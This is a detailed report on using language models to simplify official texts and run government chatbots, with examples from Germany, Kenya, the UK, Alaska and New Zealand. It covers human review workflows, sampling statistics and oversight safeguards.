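If 93% of fields are correct and errors are independent, only about half of ten-field forms will have no errors (0.93¹⁰ = 0.48). Errors probably cluster in a few bad calls, so the share would be higher. The fixed rules catch a telephone number with nine digits but not one with a wrong digit. The tests reward questions that do not repeat the caller's last answer. This keeps calls short, but the caller cannot notice that the system misheard the number unless another part of the conversation repeats it.

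A pilot with mothers in rural Maharashtra is under way, and it will be more informative than recordings of speakers who knew what to say. Filling out a form is easier for a system than answering questions, because the caller supplies the correct entries. A spoken chatbot for benefits would make speech recognition errors in addition to all the errors of a written one.

### Shorter answers and follow-up questions

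Short answers can still include the essential information. In one of Cahyono's questions, a user whose house has an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. With a saved preference for short, simple answers, Gemini replied in 23 words and still warned the user to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house, garage and windows.

Cahyono tested two ways to keep critical information in simple answers. The test questions asked for simplicity, and the users' saved notes described them as anxious and fond of short answers. The first method instructed the models never to leave out critical information and to say when details were missing. This mostly led them to mention the gaps rather than fill them. DeepSeek, for example, still left out a critical point in 31% of answers, down from 47%. The second method had the model list one to three points the user must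 know before writing the simple answer. This reduced DeepSeek's figure to 19% and Gemini's from 68% to 44%, but every model still did worse than when the question didn't ask for simplicity.

A government chatbot has an advantage here because officials could write the list of essential points for common questions themselves. For free childcare, the list might contain the country, the child's age and the income limit.

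Follow-up questions can divide a difficult task into small steps. *HoosierHelp* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that conversation can make information on social services easier to understand for people with literacy or language barriers, but most of that work examined design and feasibility. *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (2026) notes that studies of chatbot surveys have mostly involved literate people. But each follow-up question also gives people more to read and another reply to write. Speech, or buttons offering two or three replies, would reduce that effort.

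### The proposals for Kenya's eCitizen

Kenya's eCitizen platform has most of these problems. It offers more than 22,000 government services, from passports to student loans, mainly in English. The Swahili version translates little beyond the headings, and there is no audio. In *AI for eGovernance*, Amol and Wanzare (2026) interviewed six users and held a discussion with eleven more people, including two support officers from Huduma Centres, the government's walk-in service offices.

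Many people who struggle with the platform go to a cyber café and pay for help. One first-time student loan applicant did this because the forms were too long and complex to fill in on a phone. Long queues at the cafés lead to rushed data entry, and students have lost their funding because of mistakes. A support officer for the tax service said that over half of its traffic comes from cyber cafés, where attendants explain the rules and sometimes mislead people. Some taxpayers file a return declaring no income when they should claim an exemption. Customers also have to show their personal data to strangers.

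Amol and Wanzare propose adding speech input, read-aloud text, translation into Swahili and other Kenyan languages, and automatic simplification of all new official content before publication. In the longer term, they want a single spoken assistant that lets citizens complete a whole transaction in their own language. They also propose more language data, human review of the models' output, a committee with representatives of people with disabilities and low literacy, and training for support staff. For people without a smartphone, they recommend free access through USSD, a system of text menus that works on basic mobile phones.

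The proposals address real complaints, but nobody has built or tested them. The researchers chose the 17 participants because they were easy to reach, and the users among them were mostly young. USSD would help people without a smartphone, but people who cannot read a menu would need a spoken service over an ordinary call. Translation is also risky because models make more errors in languages with little training text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, lists Swahili as one of these languages, and many of Kenya's more than sixty native languages have far less text than Swahili. A wrong answer in a language readers understand may be more persuasive than an English page they know they cannot follow.

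### Keeping telephones and counters

An adviser at a counter can read a letter aloud, look at a payslip and see from a client's face that they have not understood an explanation. The client does not have to write anything or check a source. Amol and Wanzare argue that AI alone cannot overcome exclusion and want trained support staff alongside it. They also mention that Huduma Centres are unevenly distributed, especially in rural areas, so for many Kenyans the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a cyber café.

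Human help has faults too. Canadian tax advisers gave many wrong answers when auditors made test calls, and callers waited half an hour on average. In India, the number of health workers limits how many mothers can enrol. A person who cannot get through by phone may be better off with a chatbot that is usually right.

Chatbots could benefit people who never use them. Suppose an office receives 1,000 calls a day and its staff can spend 10 minutes on each. If 300 confident readers switch to the chatbot, the staff can spend about 14 minutes on each of the remaining 700 calls. Some of the Kenyan support officers hoped for this, expecting AI to free them for complex cases. If the office instead cuts its staff by 30%, the remaining callers still get 10 minutes each, although a larger share of them need extra time. If it closes the telephone line, people who cannot read the chatbot's answers have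 to pay or persuade someone else to read for them.

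## Checking simplified texts before publication

Staff who simplify a text with a language model can correct the draft before anyone relies on it. How many errors they catch depends on who reads the draft and what they compare it with.

### From machine draft to published page

Post-editing means that a person corrects a text drafted by a machine. For an official text, a thorough workflow has six steps:

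1. A subject expert, such as an officer who decides on the benefit, confirms that the source text is current and lists the facts that the simple version has to keep.
2. A language model writes a draft from the source text.
3. A language professional compares the draft with the source text, restores what is missing, explains difficult terms and improves the form.
4. The subject expert checks the edited text against the list.
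5. People from the intended readership read it and show whether they understand it. This is target-group testing.
6. The language professional rewrites whatever they misunderstood, and the subject expert checks the new wording, because a rewrite can alter a condition.

LHHH's *Leichte Sprache und KI* (2025), a set of slides from the Hamburg branch of the disability association Lebenshilfe, describes a similar division of labour. A customised version of ChatGPT writes the first draft. People then check the content, the Easy Language and the structure, revise the text with further prompts and by hand, and read it with testers.

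### Why one reviewer cannot do every check

In *Easy-read and large language models*, Freyer, Kempt and Klöser (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo simplify a sentence about the US president's veto. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds majority in both houses, but in the model's easy version, lawmakers can still make the law happen "if most of the lawmakers agree".

A language professional who checked only the style would find nothing wrong with saying that most lawmakers have to agree. Test readers would probably understand the statement and could repeat it. But "most" suggests that a simple majority is enough, so they would all have approved a false statement. A subject expert would notice the mistake and might insist on "a two-thirds majority in both houses", which is correct but hard for many readers. Testing would show this, and the language professional could then try "at least 2 out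 of every 3 members".

| Reviewer | Compares the draft with | Finds | Easily misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject expert | The law and current practice | Wrong conditions, amounts and deadlines | Terms that only specialists find obvious |
| Language professional | The source text and the rules of plain language or Easy Language | Omissions, unexplained terms, a confusing order | Errors in the source text, small changes with a legal effect |
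| People from the target group | What they already know and need to do | Misunderstandings, missing explanations | False statements that are easy to understand |

LHHH's two explanations of a credit card show that human-written texts need checking too. The AI version lists what the card can do and mentions that people can borrow money with it and have to pay it back. The human version is probably easier to follow because it starts from the bank card that readers already have, but it does not mention borrowing, which a debt adviser would want included.

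The website of BGE, Germany's federal company for radioactive waste disposal, has an Easy Language page about reporting accessibility problems (BGE, 2026). If the company does not respond, readers can turn to an arbitration office, and the page explains that arbitrating is another word for settling a dispute. Testers can show whether readers understand this explanation, but they can't tell from reading the page whether the office's telephone number is correct.

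Professionals are also unreliable judges of which words need explaining. Moreno and Martínez report that when three expert linguists marked the difficult words in 260 Spanish documents, their agreement on single words was only 0.52, where 1 would be perfect.

### What target-group testing can show

Testers should answer questions about the text or use it to carry out a task, such as finding the right form, because opinions alone can mislead. In another study that Moreno and Martínez summarise, 25 older adults and 25 people with intellectual disabilities judged simpler synonyms for difficult words. The older adults rejected every suggestion in 16.6% of cases, compared with 7.6% for the people with intellectual disabilities. The second group may have found the synonyms more helpful, or may have been more reluctant to reject them.

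A few testers can find common problems but not rare ones. If a passage confuses a share *p* of readers, the chance that at least one of *n* testers stumbles over it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A passage that confuses 30% of readers has a 66% chance of confusing at least one of three testers and an 83% chance of confusing at least one of five. For a passage that confuses 10% of readers, the chances are 27% and 41%.

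Test results also go out of date. Freyer and colleagues give the example of "pandemic", which some readers of Easy Language once needed explained, though most of them probably no longer do. An authority that reuses a tested text years later may be explaining the wrong words.

### Whether post-editing saves time

In *Beyond Readability Metrics*, Kumar, Glazko and colleagues asked 11 people at three US disability organisations how they produce plain-language texts. Five of them also assessed GPT-4o's versions of 12 documents that their organisations had already simplified by their own methods. GPT-4o's prompt included guidelines written by disability organisations.

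| Fault found by the practitioners | Documents affected, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Missing definitions | 11 |
| Inaccuracy or changed meaning | 5 |
| Unsuitable structure | 4 |
| Missing information | 3 |

The practitioners identified 54 technical terms that needed an explanation, and GPT-4o had explained none of them. The practitioners knew that a model had written the drafts, which may have made them stricter. Newer models may do better. With only 12 documents, the 95% confidence interval for the share with accuracy problems runs from about 19% to 68%.

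One participant, who used ChatGPT for council documents, said that some had taken five or six attempts. "The time I save on sentence structure," the participant said, "I lose on verification and definition work."

A hypothetical calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that writing a text by hand takes 120 minutes and checking it takes another 30. With a model, each attempt takes 10 minutes, and comparing the final draft with the source text takes 40. The 54 missing definitions average 4.5 per document, so supplying them at 10 minutes each adds 45 minutes per document.

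| Method | Attempts | Comparing | Adding definitions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | – | – | – | 150 minutes |
| Model, one attempt | 10 | 40 | 45 | 95 minutes |
| Model, six attempts | 60 | 40 | 45 | 145 minutes |

The model cuts the time needed by more than a third if the first draft is usable, but saves almost no time if it takes six attempts. Kumar and colleagues collected opinions, not timings, so their study cannot show which case is typical. One of the three organisations stopped using AI for policy texts because checking the drafts took more effort than the tool saved. One of its staff still recommended AI for describing the images on academic posters, where a mistake matters less.

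A busy office can always save more time by shortening the 40-minute comparison, but it then risks publishing more errors.

### Eight faulty pages out of 200

Suppose an authority simplifies 200 web pages with a language model. In this invented example, 20% of the drafts contain an error of meaning and reviewers catch 80% of those. If *N* is the number of pages, *e* the share with an error and *c* the share of faulty drafts that reviewers catch, then:

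faulty pages published = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) = 200 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 8

The reviewers have corrected 32 pages and may feel that the process works well, but eight incorrect pages still go online with the authority's approval.

Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as the drafts improve, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which people relied too heavily on AI recommendations even when these were wrong. Simplified texts seem likely to produce this effect because they are easy to read and a missing exception leaves no visible gap. When 5% of drafts are faulty, a reviewer reads 19 good ones for every bad one and comes to expect the next one to be fine.

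| Drafts with an error | Errors that reviewers catch | Faulty pages published |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 8 |
| 5% | 80% | 2 |
| 5% | 50% | 5 |
| 5% | 20% | 8 |

These numbers are invented too. A model that makes a quarter as many errors would normally still be an improvement, but an authority that expects only two faulty pages could get five. In the last row, careless checking cancels the whole benefit of the better model.

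An authority can measure how well its reviewers work by planting known errors in some drafts and removing any that remain before publication. If reviewers find 16 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a Wilson interval from 58% to 92%. For the 200 pages, this means 3 to 17 faulty pages. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because reviewers who spot every misspelled office name may still overlook a missing "unless".

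Having two people check the same drafts separately gives another estimate. Suppose one finds 32 faulty pages and the other 30, and 24 of these are the same pages. If they work independently, the estimated total is:

32 × 30 / 24 = 40

Together they have found 32 + 30 − 24 = 38 pages, so about 2 remain. The estimate is too low if both tend to miss the same errors, which is likely when both read the simplified version first and check the source text only when something seems odd.

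### A list of facts to keep

Reviewers who read a draft from beginning to end look for mistakes in what is there, so they can easily miss a fact that has been left out. If they check the draft against a list of facts from the original, they have to decide whether each one is included. The invented heating notice contained nine facts, one of which was that people with a training grant can still claim if a child under 18 lives with them. A reviewer checking for that fact would find that the faulty version omits it.

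The reviewer also has to check that the source text supports every statement in the draft. Otherwise, nobody would notice the invented promise that the office helps with the form, because it contradicts nothing on the list.

For the 200 pages, the effect might look like this:

| Error in the draft | Faulty drafts | Caught by ordinary reading | Caught with the list and the reverse check |
|---|---|---|---|
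| Missing fact | 16 | 10 | 15 |
| Altered fact | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Added claim | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 32 | 38 |

In this invented case, the number of faulty pages published falls from eight to two, mainly because reviewers find more of the omissions.

The subject expert should write the list before seeing the draft, since the draft would influence what seems important. A language model could suggest entries, but it might leave the same exception out of both the list and the text. Freyer and colleagues want specific guidelines on which information a simplified text must keep, and point out that the right amount depends on the readers. The expert can therefore separate facts that must stay from facts that a short note with a telephone number can replace.

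One of the US organisations already applies a strict rule of this kind. If the original contains a list, the plain version must name every item and may not end in "and more". GPT-4o broke this rule in a text on second-degree murder. The original described a killing by an act "imminently dangerous to another", but the model wrote that the offence covers serious crimes such as kidnapping and robbery, "and more".

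Software can help by placing each simplified statement beside the original sentence it comes from. Highlighting every change, as a word processor does, is less useful because simplification changes almost every sentence. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the software should also prompt the reviewer for approval whenever a draft shortens a list.

### A framework for deciding what experts read

Moreno and Martínez propose a procedure in which experts do not necessarily review every text. People "in the loop" guide the model while it writes, for example by accepting or rejecting a synonym. Afterwards, experts "on the loop" approve, edit or send back the texts that software selects for them by fixed rules.

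Under one rule, an expert reviews a simplified text if its readability score is above 80 and its BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, is below 0.85. The rule is meant to catch texts that are easy to read but differ in meaning from the original. Because both conditions have to apply, a text with a readability score of 75 and a badly distorted meaning does not trigger a review. Dropping a "not" from the original might not trigger one either. The thresholds are examples, and an authority could add a rule for missing mandatory content, which would work well with a list of facts.

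The framework also combines three scores into a quality index:

index = 0.4 × readability + 0.3 × fidelity + 0.3 × structure

A draft that scored 0.95 for readability, 0.70 for fidelity and 0.95 for structure would have a weighted index of 0.875. A more faithful draft that scored 0.70, 0.98 and 0.85 would have an index of only 0.829. Moreno and Martínez describe the weights as a starting point, but ranking the less faithful draft higher is the wrong result for a text about entitlements. The experts' checklist has a similar weakness. A text passes if it meets two thirds of the criteria, so it can leave out essential information and still pass on vocabulary, sentences, structure and visual aids.

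Even when the software approves texts automatically, experts sample 5% to 10% of them. A sample can reveal a problem with the system, but it leaves most individual errors in place. Suppose the rules flag 50 of the 200 drafts, including 25 of the 40 faulty ones, and experts catch 80% of the errors they see. They correct 20 of the flagged drafts. A 10% sample of the other 150 contains 1.5 faulty drafts on average, of which they catch 1.2. The experts read only 65 drafts in total, but about 19 faulty pages go online, compared with 8 if they read everything.

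Moreno and Martínez rule out automatic approval for high-risk texts such as drug dosages and legal warnings in contracts. Rules on who may claim a benefit surely belong in the same category, so if the 200 drafts concerned benefits, experts would have to review them all. Automatic approval would save review work on pages about subjects such as opening hours and events.

In one worked example, the model simplifies a text on hunting licences by replacing the Spanish word *trámites* (administrative procedures) with *papeleos* (paperwork), which an expert rejects as too colloquial. The approved version, *trámites administrativos*, keeps the supposedly difficult word. The expert's correction preserves precision, but only readers could say whether the sentence became easier. Moreno and Martínez based parts of the framework on user studies but report no trial of the whole procedure.

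### How organisations and municipalities use the tools

Two of the three US organisations still use AI. Staff at a state council for people with developmental disabilities draft with ChatGPT and check that no information is missing. A national network of university centres treats the output as a starting point, and people with disabilities help lead its writing. The third organisation, which translates bills and ballot measures, has two analysts review each text and has stopped using AI for this work.

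The Autistic Self Advocacy Network, a US organisation run by autistic people, says it is "very worried" about people using AI to translate texts into plain language. In its 2025 statement, as summarised by Kumar and colleagues, the network argues that models can introduce errors, leave out important details and produce texts that only look simpler. In Germany, LV Selbsthilfe Berlin (2025), an association of self-help groups, taught a workshop on AI and simple texts, but told participants that the target group must check any text in Easy Language.

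Approval by professionals does not prove that readers understand a text. Kumar and colleagues also measured the reading level of 33 plain-language documents by four organisations, using a formula based on sentence and word length. The average was US tenth grade, while published guidelines recommend a level between third and eighth grade. Staff said that the documents served their readers well, and they may be right, since a necessary legal term raises the measured level even when the text explains it. But the study did not test readers, so it does not show whether they understood the documents.

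Vitako, the association of municipal IT providers, published *Generative KI in Kommunalverwaltungen* (2025) with KGSt, an advisory body for local government. Under its advice to German municipalities, staff may not use a model's output directly as the final result. They have to check whether it is correct and ethically acceptable, and compare it with their own specialist knowledge. A person remains responsible for the result. Texts for the public should include a note disclosing the use of AI.

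The disclosure rule exempts tools that only correct or adapt the language, with spell-checking and translation as examples. An office could easily decide that simplification is also exempt, although a simplified text often differs from the original in content.

In a fictional example from the guideline, a parks officer needs signs for a park that is closed because of caterpillars. Neither he nor his colleagues have experience with plain language, so he asks a model for a text in plain German and a Spanish version. He deletes an unnecessary sentence, adds his telephone number and has the signs printed. Vitako praises his caution, mainly because he entered no personal data. His check is probably enough for a sign about caterpillars, but the same procedure would be risky for a benefit notice. Nobody with language expertise sees the text, no reader tests it, and the example does not mention who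 checks the Spanish.

Authorities may also find it hard to enforce any workflow. In an early 2025 survey cited by Vitako, 43% of public employees said they used freely available AI tools, while only 26% used tools provided by their administration. A review step built into the official software will not catch a draft copied from a private account.

### Is an unchecked text better than none?

Few official texts exist in Easy Language. BFIT-Bund's *Leichte Sprache auf Websites*, guidance from the federal body that monitors digital accessibility, explains that the law requires German federal websites to provide an introduction to their main content in Easy Language, help with navigation, an explanation of the accessibility statement and pointers to further material. The guidance recommends adding common services, such as applying for an identity card, and allows authorities to postpone services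 that few people need. At the Swiss prices for professional translation, 200 standard pages would cost 30,000 to 60,000 francs. Public capacity is small too. The Bundesregierung's *Beteiligung von Betroffenen beim Aufbau des Bundeskompetenzzentrums Deutsche Gebärdensprache und Leichte Sprache* (2026), a reply to members of parliament, concerns a planned federal centre for sign language and Easy Language, for which the bill provides four full-time posts at first.

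Supporters of publishing unchecked texts can argue that insisting on perfect texts leaves most people with nothing. If 160 of 200 machine-written pages are right, readers of those 160 gain information that they would otherwise have to get from a relative or carer, perhaps after showing them a private letter. Freyer and colleagues regard independence from such help as a matter of justice. They also hold that fallibility is no reason to reject a technology altogether. Human translators also leave things out, and nobody demands that they be free of error.

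If an authority withheld unchecked simplified texts, readers could still get them from chatbots. Many people with disabilities already use chatbots, and ASERT's *Using AI Chatbots*, a guide from an autism service in Pennsylvania, teaches them how to do so more safely. An authority that provided the texts itself could at least make sure that the model works from the current page. The technology could cover a whole website. Färber Lab's *Klartext* describes a project to translate the websites of a German university and a research centre without rewriting each page by hand. The Institute on Community Integration's *Plain Language*, from the University of Minnesota, calls for information that adapts to each person, but no staff could check a separate version for every reader.

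Opponents reply that the people who depend on a simplified text are the least able to notice an error in it, because they cannot read the source text that would reveal the mistake. Freyer and colleagues add that other sources for checking facts may be just as difficult. A person who helps someone with a letter may also notice that it is a scam or that a claim sounds wrong, and an automatic version removes this protection.

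A wrong page can also be worse than a missing one. Someone who is wrongly told in clear words that they are not eligible will probably stop looking, while someone who finds nothing they understand still has a reason to call the office. In Google's experiment, simplified texts made readers more confident, and an official logo adds to their trust. Opponents also object that it is unequal to give fluent readers a page that an official has approved and people with disabilities one that nobody has read. Once the website appears fully translated, the authority has less reason to pay for better texts or testers.

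Much of the disagreement comes down to how the harm of a wrong page compares with the benefit of a right one. Let *B* be the benefit of a correct page compared with having no page, *H* the harm of a faulty one and *e* the share of faulty pages. Publishing does more good than harm on average if:

(1 − *e*) × *B* > *e* × *H*, or *H* / *B* < (1 − *e*) / *e*

If 20% of pages contain errors, publishing them does more good than harm overall only if a faulty page does less than four times as much harm as a correct page does good (0.80 / 0.20 = 4). If reviewers reduce the share to 4%, this limit rises to 24. A wrong opening time causes a wasted trip, which is about as bad as the correct time is useful, so publishing opening times unchecked is well within the limit. A wrong deadline for an objection can make someone lose a year of benefits, while the correct page may only save them a telephone call,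 so the harm far exceeds the limit. A correct page does more good where nobody answers the telephone, so the case for publishing is stronger in badly staffed offices.

A good average result does not resolve the objection about inequality, because some people lose while others gain. A parent who misses a benefit gets nothing from the 160 correct pages. This is a good reason to set a stricter limit than the formula gives for texts about rights and duties.

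Cost also justifies skipping some checks more than others. Suppose a subject expert needs 30 minutes to list the facts on a page and 15 to check the draft in both directions. For 200 pages, that is 150 hours, or about four weeks of work for one person. An authority that can run a website can usually afford this. Language professionals and testers are harder to find, so a small budget may justify publishing a text that no one from the target group has tested, but it hardly justifies publishing one that no one has compared with the rules.

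An untested text should not carry the Easy Language label, because readers would expect more checking than the authority has done. A note saying that a computer wrote the text and nobody checked it would be honest, but readers who cannot check the text themselves can do little with the warning unless it includes a telephone number.

Authorities can also publish less text per page. A version of the heating notice could state only what the supplement is for, that there are income limits and exceptions, when the application has to arrive and whom to call. An officer could check these few statements in minutes.

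## Overseeing answers that nobody reads first

An officer can check a simplified page once and publish it for everyone, but a chatbot writes a new answer to every question. In the seven weeks between its soft launch and its official launch, GOV.UK Chat handled about 300 questions a day. At three minutes per answer, two or three people could have checked them all. But users would have waited far longer than the usual 10.7 seconds, and someone who asked at night would have had no answer until morning.

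The number of answers may also grow. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and that the government believes the chatbot could handle up to half of the queries. Checking 50,000 answers a day would take more than 300 people.

An authority that lets a chatbot answer at once can place its checks elsewhere:

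| Safeguard | When it acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-scored tests | Before release | They cover only the questions that the testers chose |
| Staged pilots | Before full release | A small group of users rarely meets a rare error |
| Sampling of real conversations | After the answer | Most answers remain unread |
| Automatic flags for human review | Usually after the answer | Errors that look normal get through |
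| Handover to staff | During the conversation | Someone has to notice that the user needs help |
| Approved texts as the only source | While the model writes | The model can still misread them or add to them |
| An adviser between model and citizen | Before the citizen gets the answer | It takes staff time for every question |

Only the last of these has a person read every answer before the user sees it. Sampling and flags mostly protect later users, because the person who asked has already read the answer.

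### Tests before release

The Government Digital Service evaluates GOV.UK Chat in three layers: automated tests, manual evaluation and automated monitoring of live use. For the automated tests, developers pair typical questions with an "ideal answer". When they change the system, they rerun these questions, and a language model compares the new answers with the ideal ones. Other tests check whether the chatbot sorts messages correctly, for example as requests for advice. DSIT says the test sets are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which subjects they cover.

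In the manual layer, content designers and subject experts from several departments read conversations and score the answers. Specialists also red-team the chatbot, which means they deliberately try to make it fail. The AI Security Institute, a government research body, took part in the red teaming.

The two pilots then tested the chatbot in more realistic use. In the web pilot, the Government Digital Service scored 1,084 answers by hand, equal to about 4.5% of the questions asked. It also watched 99 people attempt five timed tasks each and had 15 people keep a diary for a week. In the smaller app pilot, it reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions, half the total. It then opened the chatbot to all users of the app, at first without advertising it.

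Starting small limits the damage from undiscovered faults. A fault that spoils 1% of answers would have produced about 27 bad ones in the app pilot, but would produce 500 a day in a service that answers 50,000 questions daily.

The pilots missed some errors. LITRG tested the chatbot with common tax questions in the month of the official launch and got a wrong answer about giving a house to a sister. Its specialists thought the chatbot's accuracy on tax was lower than the official figure for all subjects, although they had asked far fewer questions than that figure was based on. An authority could invite such groups to test a chatbot before launch, when a wrong answer harms nobody.

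### Alaska's probate assistant

Alaska's court system delayed its chatbot, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), because of what it found in testing. AVA answers questions about probate, the court process for distributing a dead person's property. The project was supposed to take three months but took more than fifteen, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026).

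AVA was meant to use only the court's probate documents, but early versions told people looking for legal help to try the alumni network of Alaska's law school, although Alaska has no law school. Aubrie Souza, a consultant on the project, said such hallucinations occurred with every model the team tried.

The team wrote 91 test questions, such as which form to use to transfer a dead relative's car. *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026) describes how staff put each question to AVA, recorded the answer and judged its accuracy and clarity, and the developer then refined the system. This took so long that the team cut the list to 16 questions (15 in the podcast's account). The shorter list included questions that AVA had got wrong before, complicated ones and basic ones that people were likely to ask often.

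A short list like this can show whether an old error has come back, but it is a poor measure of general accuracy because the developer has already adjusted the system to these questions. The same doubt applies to another legal chatbot whose developers, according to Thomson Reuters, reached 99% accuracy through repeated testing and refinement. If they scored it on questions they had used to refine it, it would probably score lower on new ones.

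Running AVA is cheap. In one configuration, 20 queries cost about 11 cents, so 15,000 would cost about $80. Having people check the answers costs much more. If a lawyer paid $50 an hour needs ten minutes to assess each answer, assessing the answers to all 91 questions once costs about $760, as much as running nearly 140,000 queries.

The court had hoped AVA would match the staff of its family law helpline. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, said the team was not confident a chatbot could do this, because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete. The court released AVA in January 2026, after a year's delay, with a more modest aim. The delay protected people from AVA's errors but also left them without its help at night.

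### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose that experts read a random sample of answers and find no serious error. The true error rate may still be above zero, because the sample may simply have missed the bad answers. If a share *p* of all answers contains a serious error, the chance that *n* random answers are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

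(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Under the statistical rule of three, if 300 checked answers contain no errors, the true error rate may still be as high as 3/300, or 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The rule matters most for errors that are rare but serious. For example, a chatbot might tell someone that the deadline to appeal the loss of a benefit has passed when two weeks remain. The table shows how many such answers could be sent even though the experts had found none. The first volume is from GOV.UK Chat's first seven weeks, and the second is the 50,000 queries a day that might move from a call centre to the chatbot. The last column assumes three minutes per answer.

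| Clean answers in the sample | Highest plausible rate | Grave errors in 15,000 answers | Grave errors per day at 50,000 answers | Time to read the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | up to 150 | up to 500 | 15 hours |
| 1,338 | 0.22% | up to 34 | up to 112 | 67 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 15 | up to 50 | 150 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | up to 1 or 2 | up to 5 | 1,500 hours |

The second row uses the number of answers reviewed in the app pilot and assumes, hypothetically, that none contained a grave error. The figures are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. But to rule out more than five grave errors a day at the larger volume, an authority needs roughly a year of one person's work reviewing answers, and the review must find no grave errors.

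These figures hold only if the experts recognise every grave error they read. If they notice only a share *d* of such errors, the limit rises to 3 / (*n* × *d*). For example, experts who miss half of the errors and find none in 300 answers can rule out only a rate above 2%.

Serious errors may also be concentrated in a few subjects. If 2% of users ask about appeals, a random sample of 300 answers contains about six on that subject. Even if all six are correct, the error rate on appeals could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/6), since the shortcut works only for larger samples). Reviewers therefore learn more about appeals by sampling 300 answers on that subject alone.

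The rule does not strictly apply to AVA's test questions, because the team picked them by hand. Even if the team had picked them at random, 16 correct answers out of 16 would be compatible with an error rate of up to 17%, and 91 out of 91 with a rate of up to about 3%.

### Finding errors in real conversations

Staff can read a public chatbot's answers after it has given them. DSIT's transparency record for GOV.UK Chat names the Government Digital Service's Director of Products and Services as the senior responsible owner. The service's AI team monitors the chatbot and can look up questions and answers for 12 months. An internal program shows the team overall performance, answer quality and attempts at misuse.

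The record gives more detail about data than about oversight. It leaves out how many conversations the team reads, how quickly someone must deal with a suspected error, and whether anyone informs the user. It also covers the October 2025 pilot, which had at most 2,000 users over four weeks, so it is a poor guide to how the team monitors a service open to the app's 563,000 registered users.

The Alaska Court System also keeps transcripts and may review them. Its *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* adds that outside organisations may audit the answers and publish a report. Such an audit would be more convincing than a figure from the chatbot's own developers, but so far the court mentions it only as a possibility.

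Automatic monitoring can direct staff to the conversations most likely to contain a problem. In the third layer of GOV.UK Chat's evaluation, a program tracks live use and flags possible safety and quality issues for human review. An invented example shows how useful this can be. Suppose that 15 of 15,000 answers contain a grave error. The program flags 12 of these, along with 5% of the good answers, so staff have 761 answers to read:

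| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Grave error | 12 | 3 |
| No grave error | 749 | 14,236 |

Only about one flag in 63 is justified, and a tired reviewer may start dismissing them. But checking flagged answers is a much better use of time than checking answers at random, since 761 random answers would contain fewer than one grave error on average. The three unflagged errors are harder to find, because a random sample of 300 unflagged answers would have only a 6% chance of including any of them. Planted errors can show how many errors the program misses, as they can with human reviewers.

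Finding an error in an answer helps the person who received it only if someone can tell them. GOV.UK Chat users sign in with an account that requires an email address. If stored conversations can be linked to accounts, the Government Digital Service could send a correction to everyone who received the same wrong advice, such as an incorrect deadline. For an anonymous chatbot, a notice on the website may be the only option.

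### Handing the conversation to staff

In a handover, a person takes over when the chatbot cannot help. The Government Digital Service is working towards this, but its *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) envisages passing users to a department's "AI agent or service", so some users may be passed from one chatbot to another.

Handing questions over to people also requires enough advisers to answer them. In the app pilot, the chatbot left 12% of the questions within its scope unanswered. At 50,000 such questions a day, 6,000 would need an adviser. These would probably include many of the most complicated questions, and each might take longer than the average call did before the chatbot was introduced.

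The larger problem is that a confident wrong answer does not trigger a handover. Someone wrongly told that their appeal is too late will think they have a complete answer. An authority can reduce this risk by sending every question on certain subjects to a person, whatever the model's answer, or by adding the office's telephone number to each answer about a refusal or a deadline.

### Approved texts and approved answers

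GOV.UK Chat and AVA are meant to answer only from official pages. The team behind Govt.nz, New Zealand's central government website, piloted an assistant that was meant to do the same. The team compared seven language models and extensively tested two of them, Gemini and Claude Sonnet.

Eighty-five percent of participants found the assistant more efficient than their previous way of looking for government information. But it sometimes gave incorrect details, invented links or misunderstood a question and answered with too much certainty. It also used outdated pages when better ones were available, because the team had not told it which sources to prefer. It sometimes tried to work out whether users were eligible for a service, which other official tools already did.

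The team improved the assistant by having it ask clarifying questions, show its sources and point out when it was uncertain. In early tests, better instructions raised the models' performance by 77% to 115%. These are relative figures, so an improvement of 100% could mean a rise from 20% to 40% correct or from 45% to 90%. The team's account gives neither a cost nor an error rate, and without an error rate another government cannot tell whether the assistant was accurate enough to release.

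During the pilot, the assistant also unexpectedly revealed duplicate, outdated and contradictory official pages. Correcting them helps every reader, including those who never use a chatbot.

A stricter method is to approve whole answers in advance and have the program only choose among them. The program cannot invent a law school that doesn't exist, but it can still choose the wrong answer. A foster parent who asks how to apply for free childcare might get the approved answer for other working parents, which is correct for them but not for foster parents. Experts also have to find and revise each stored answer that a new rule affects. The method suits common questions whose answers depend on few facts, such as how long a passport is valid.

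### An adviser between the model and the citizen

Citizens Advice, a network of charities in England and Wales that gives free advice on benefits, debt and housing, uses a language model without letting it speak to clients. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes its tool, Caddy:

1. A client asks an adviser a question, and the adviser puts it to Caddy.
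2. Caddy searches approved sources and drafts a response with links. SCVO's *Building Caddy, an AI support tool for advisor teams* (2025) names GOV.UK and AdviserNet among these sources.
3. A supervisor approves or rejects the draft and can add comments.
4. The adviser receives the approved response and explains it to the client.

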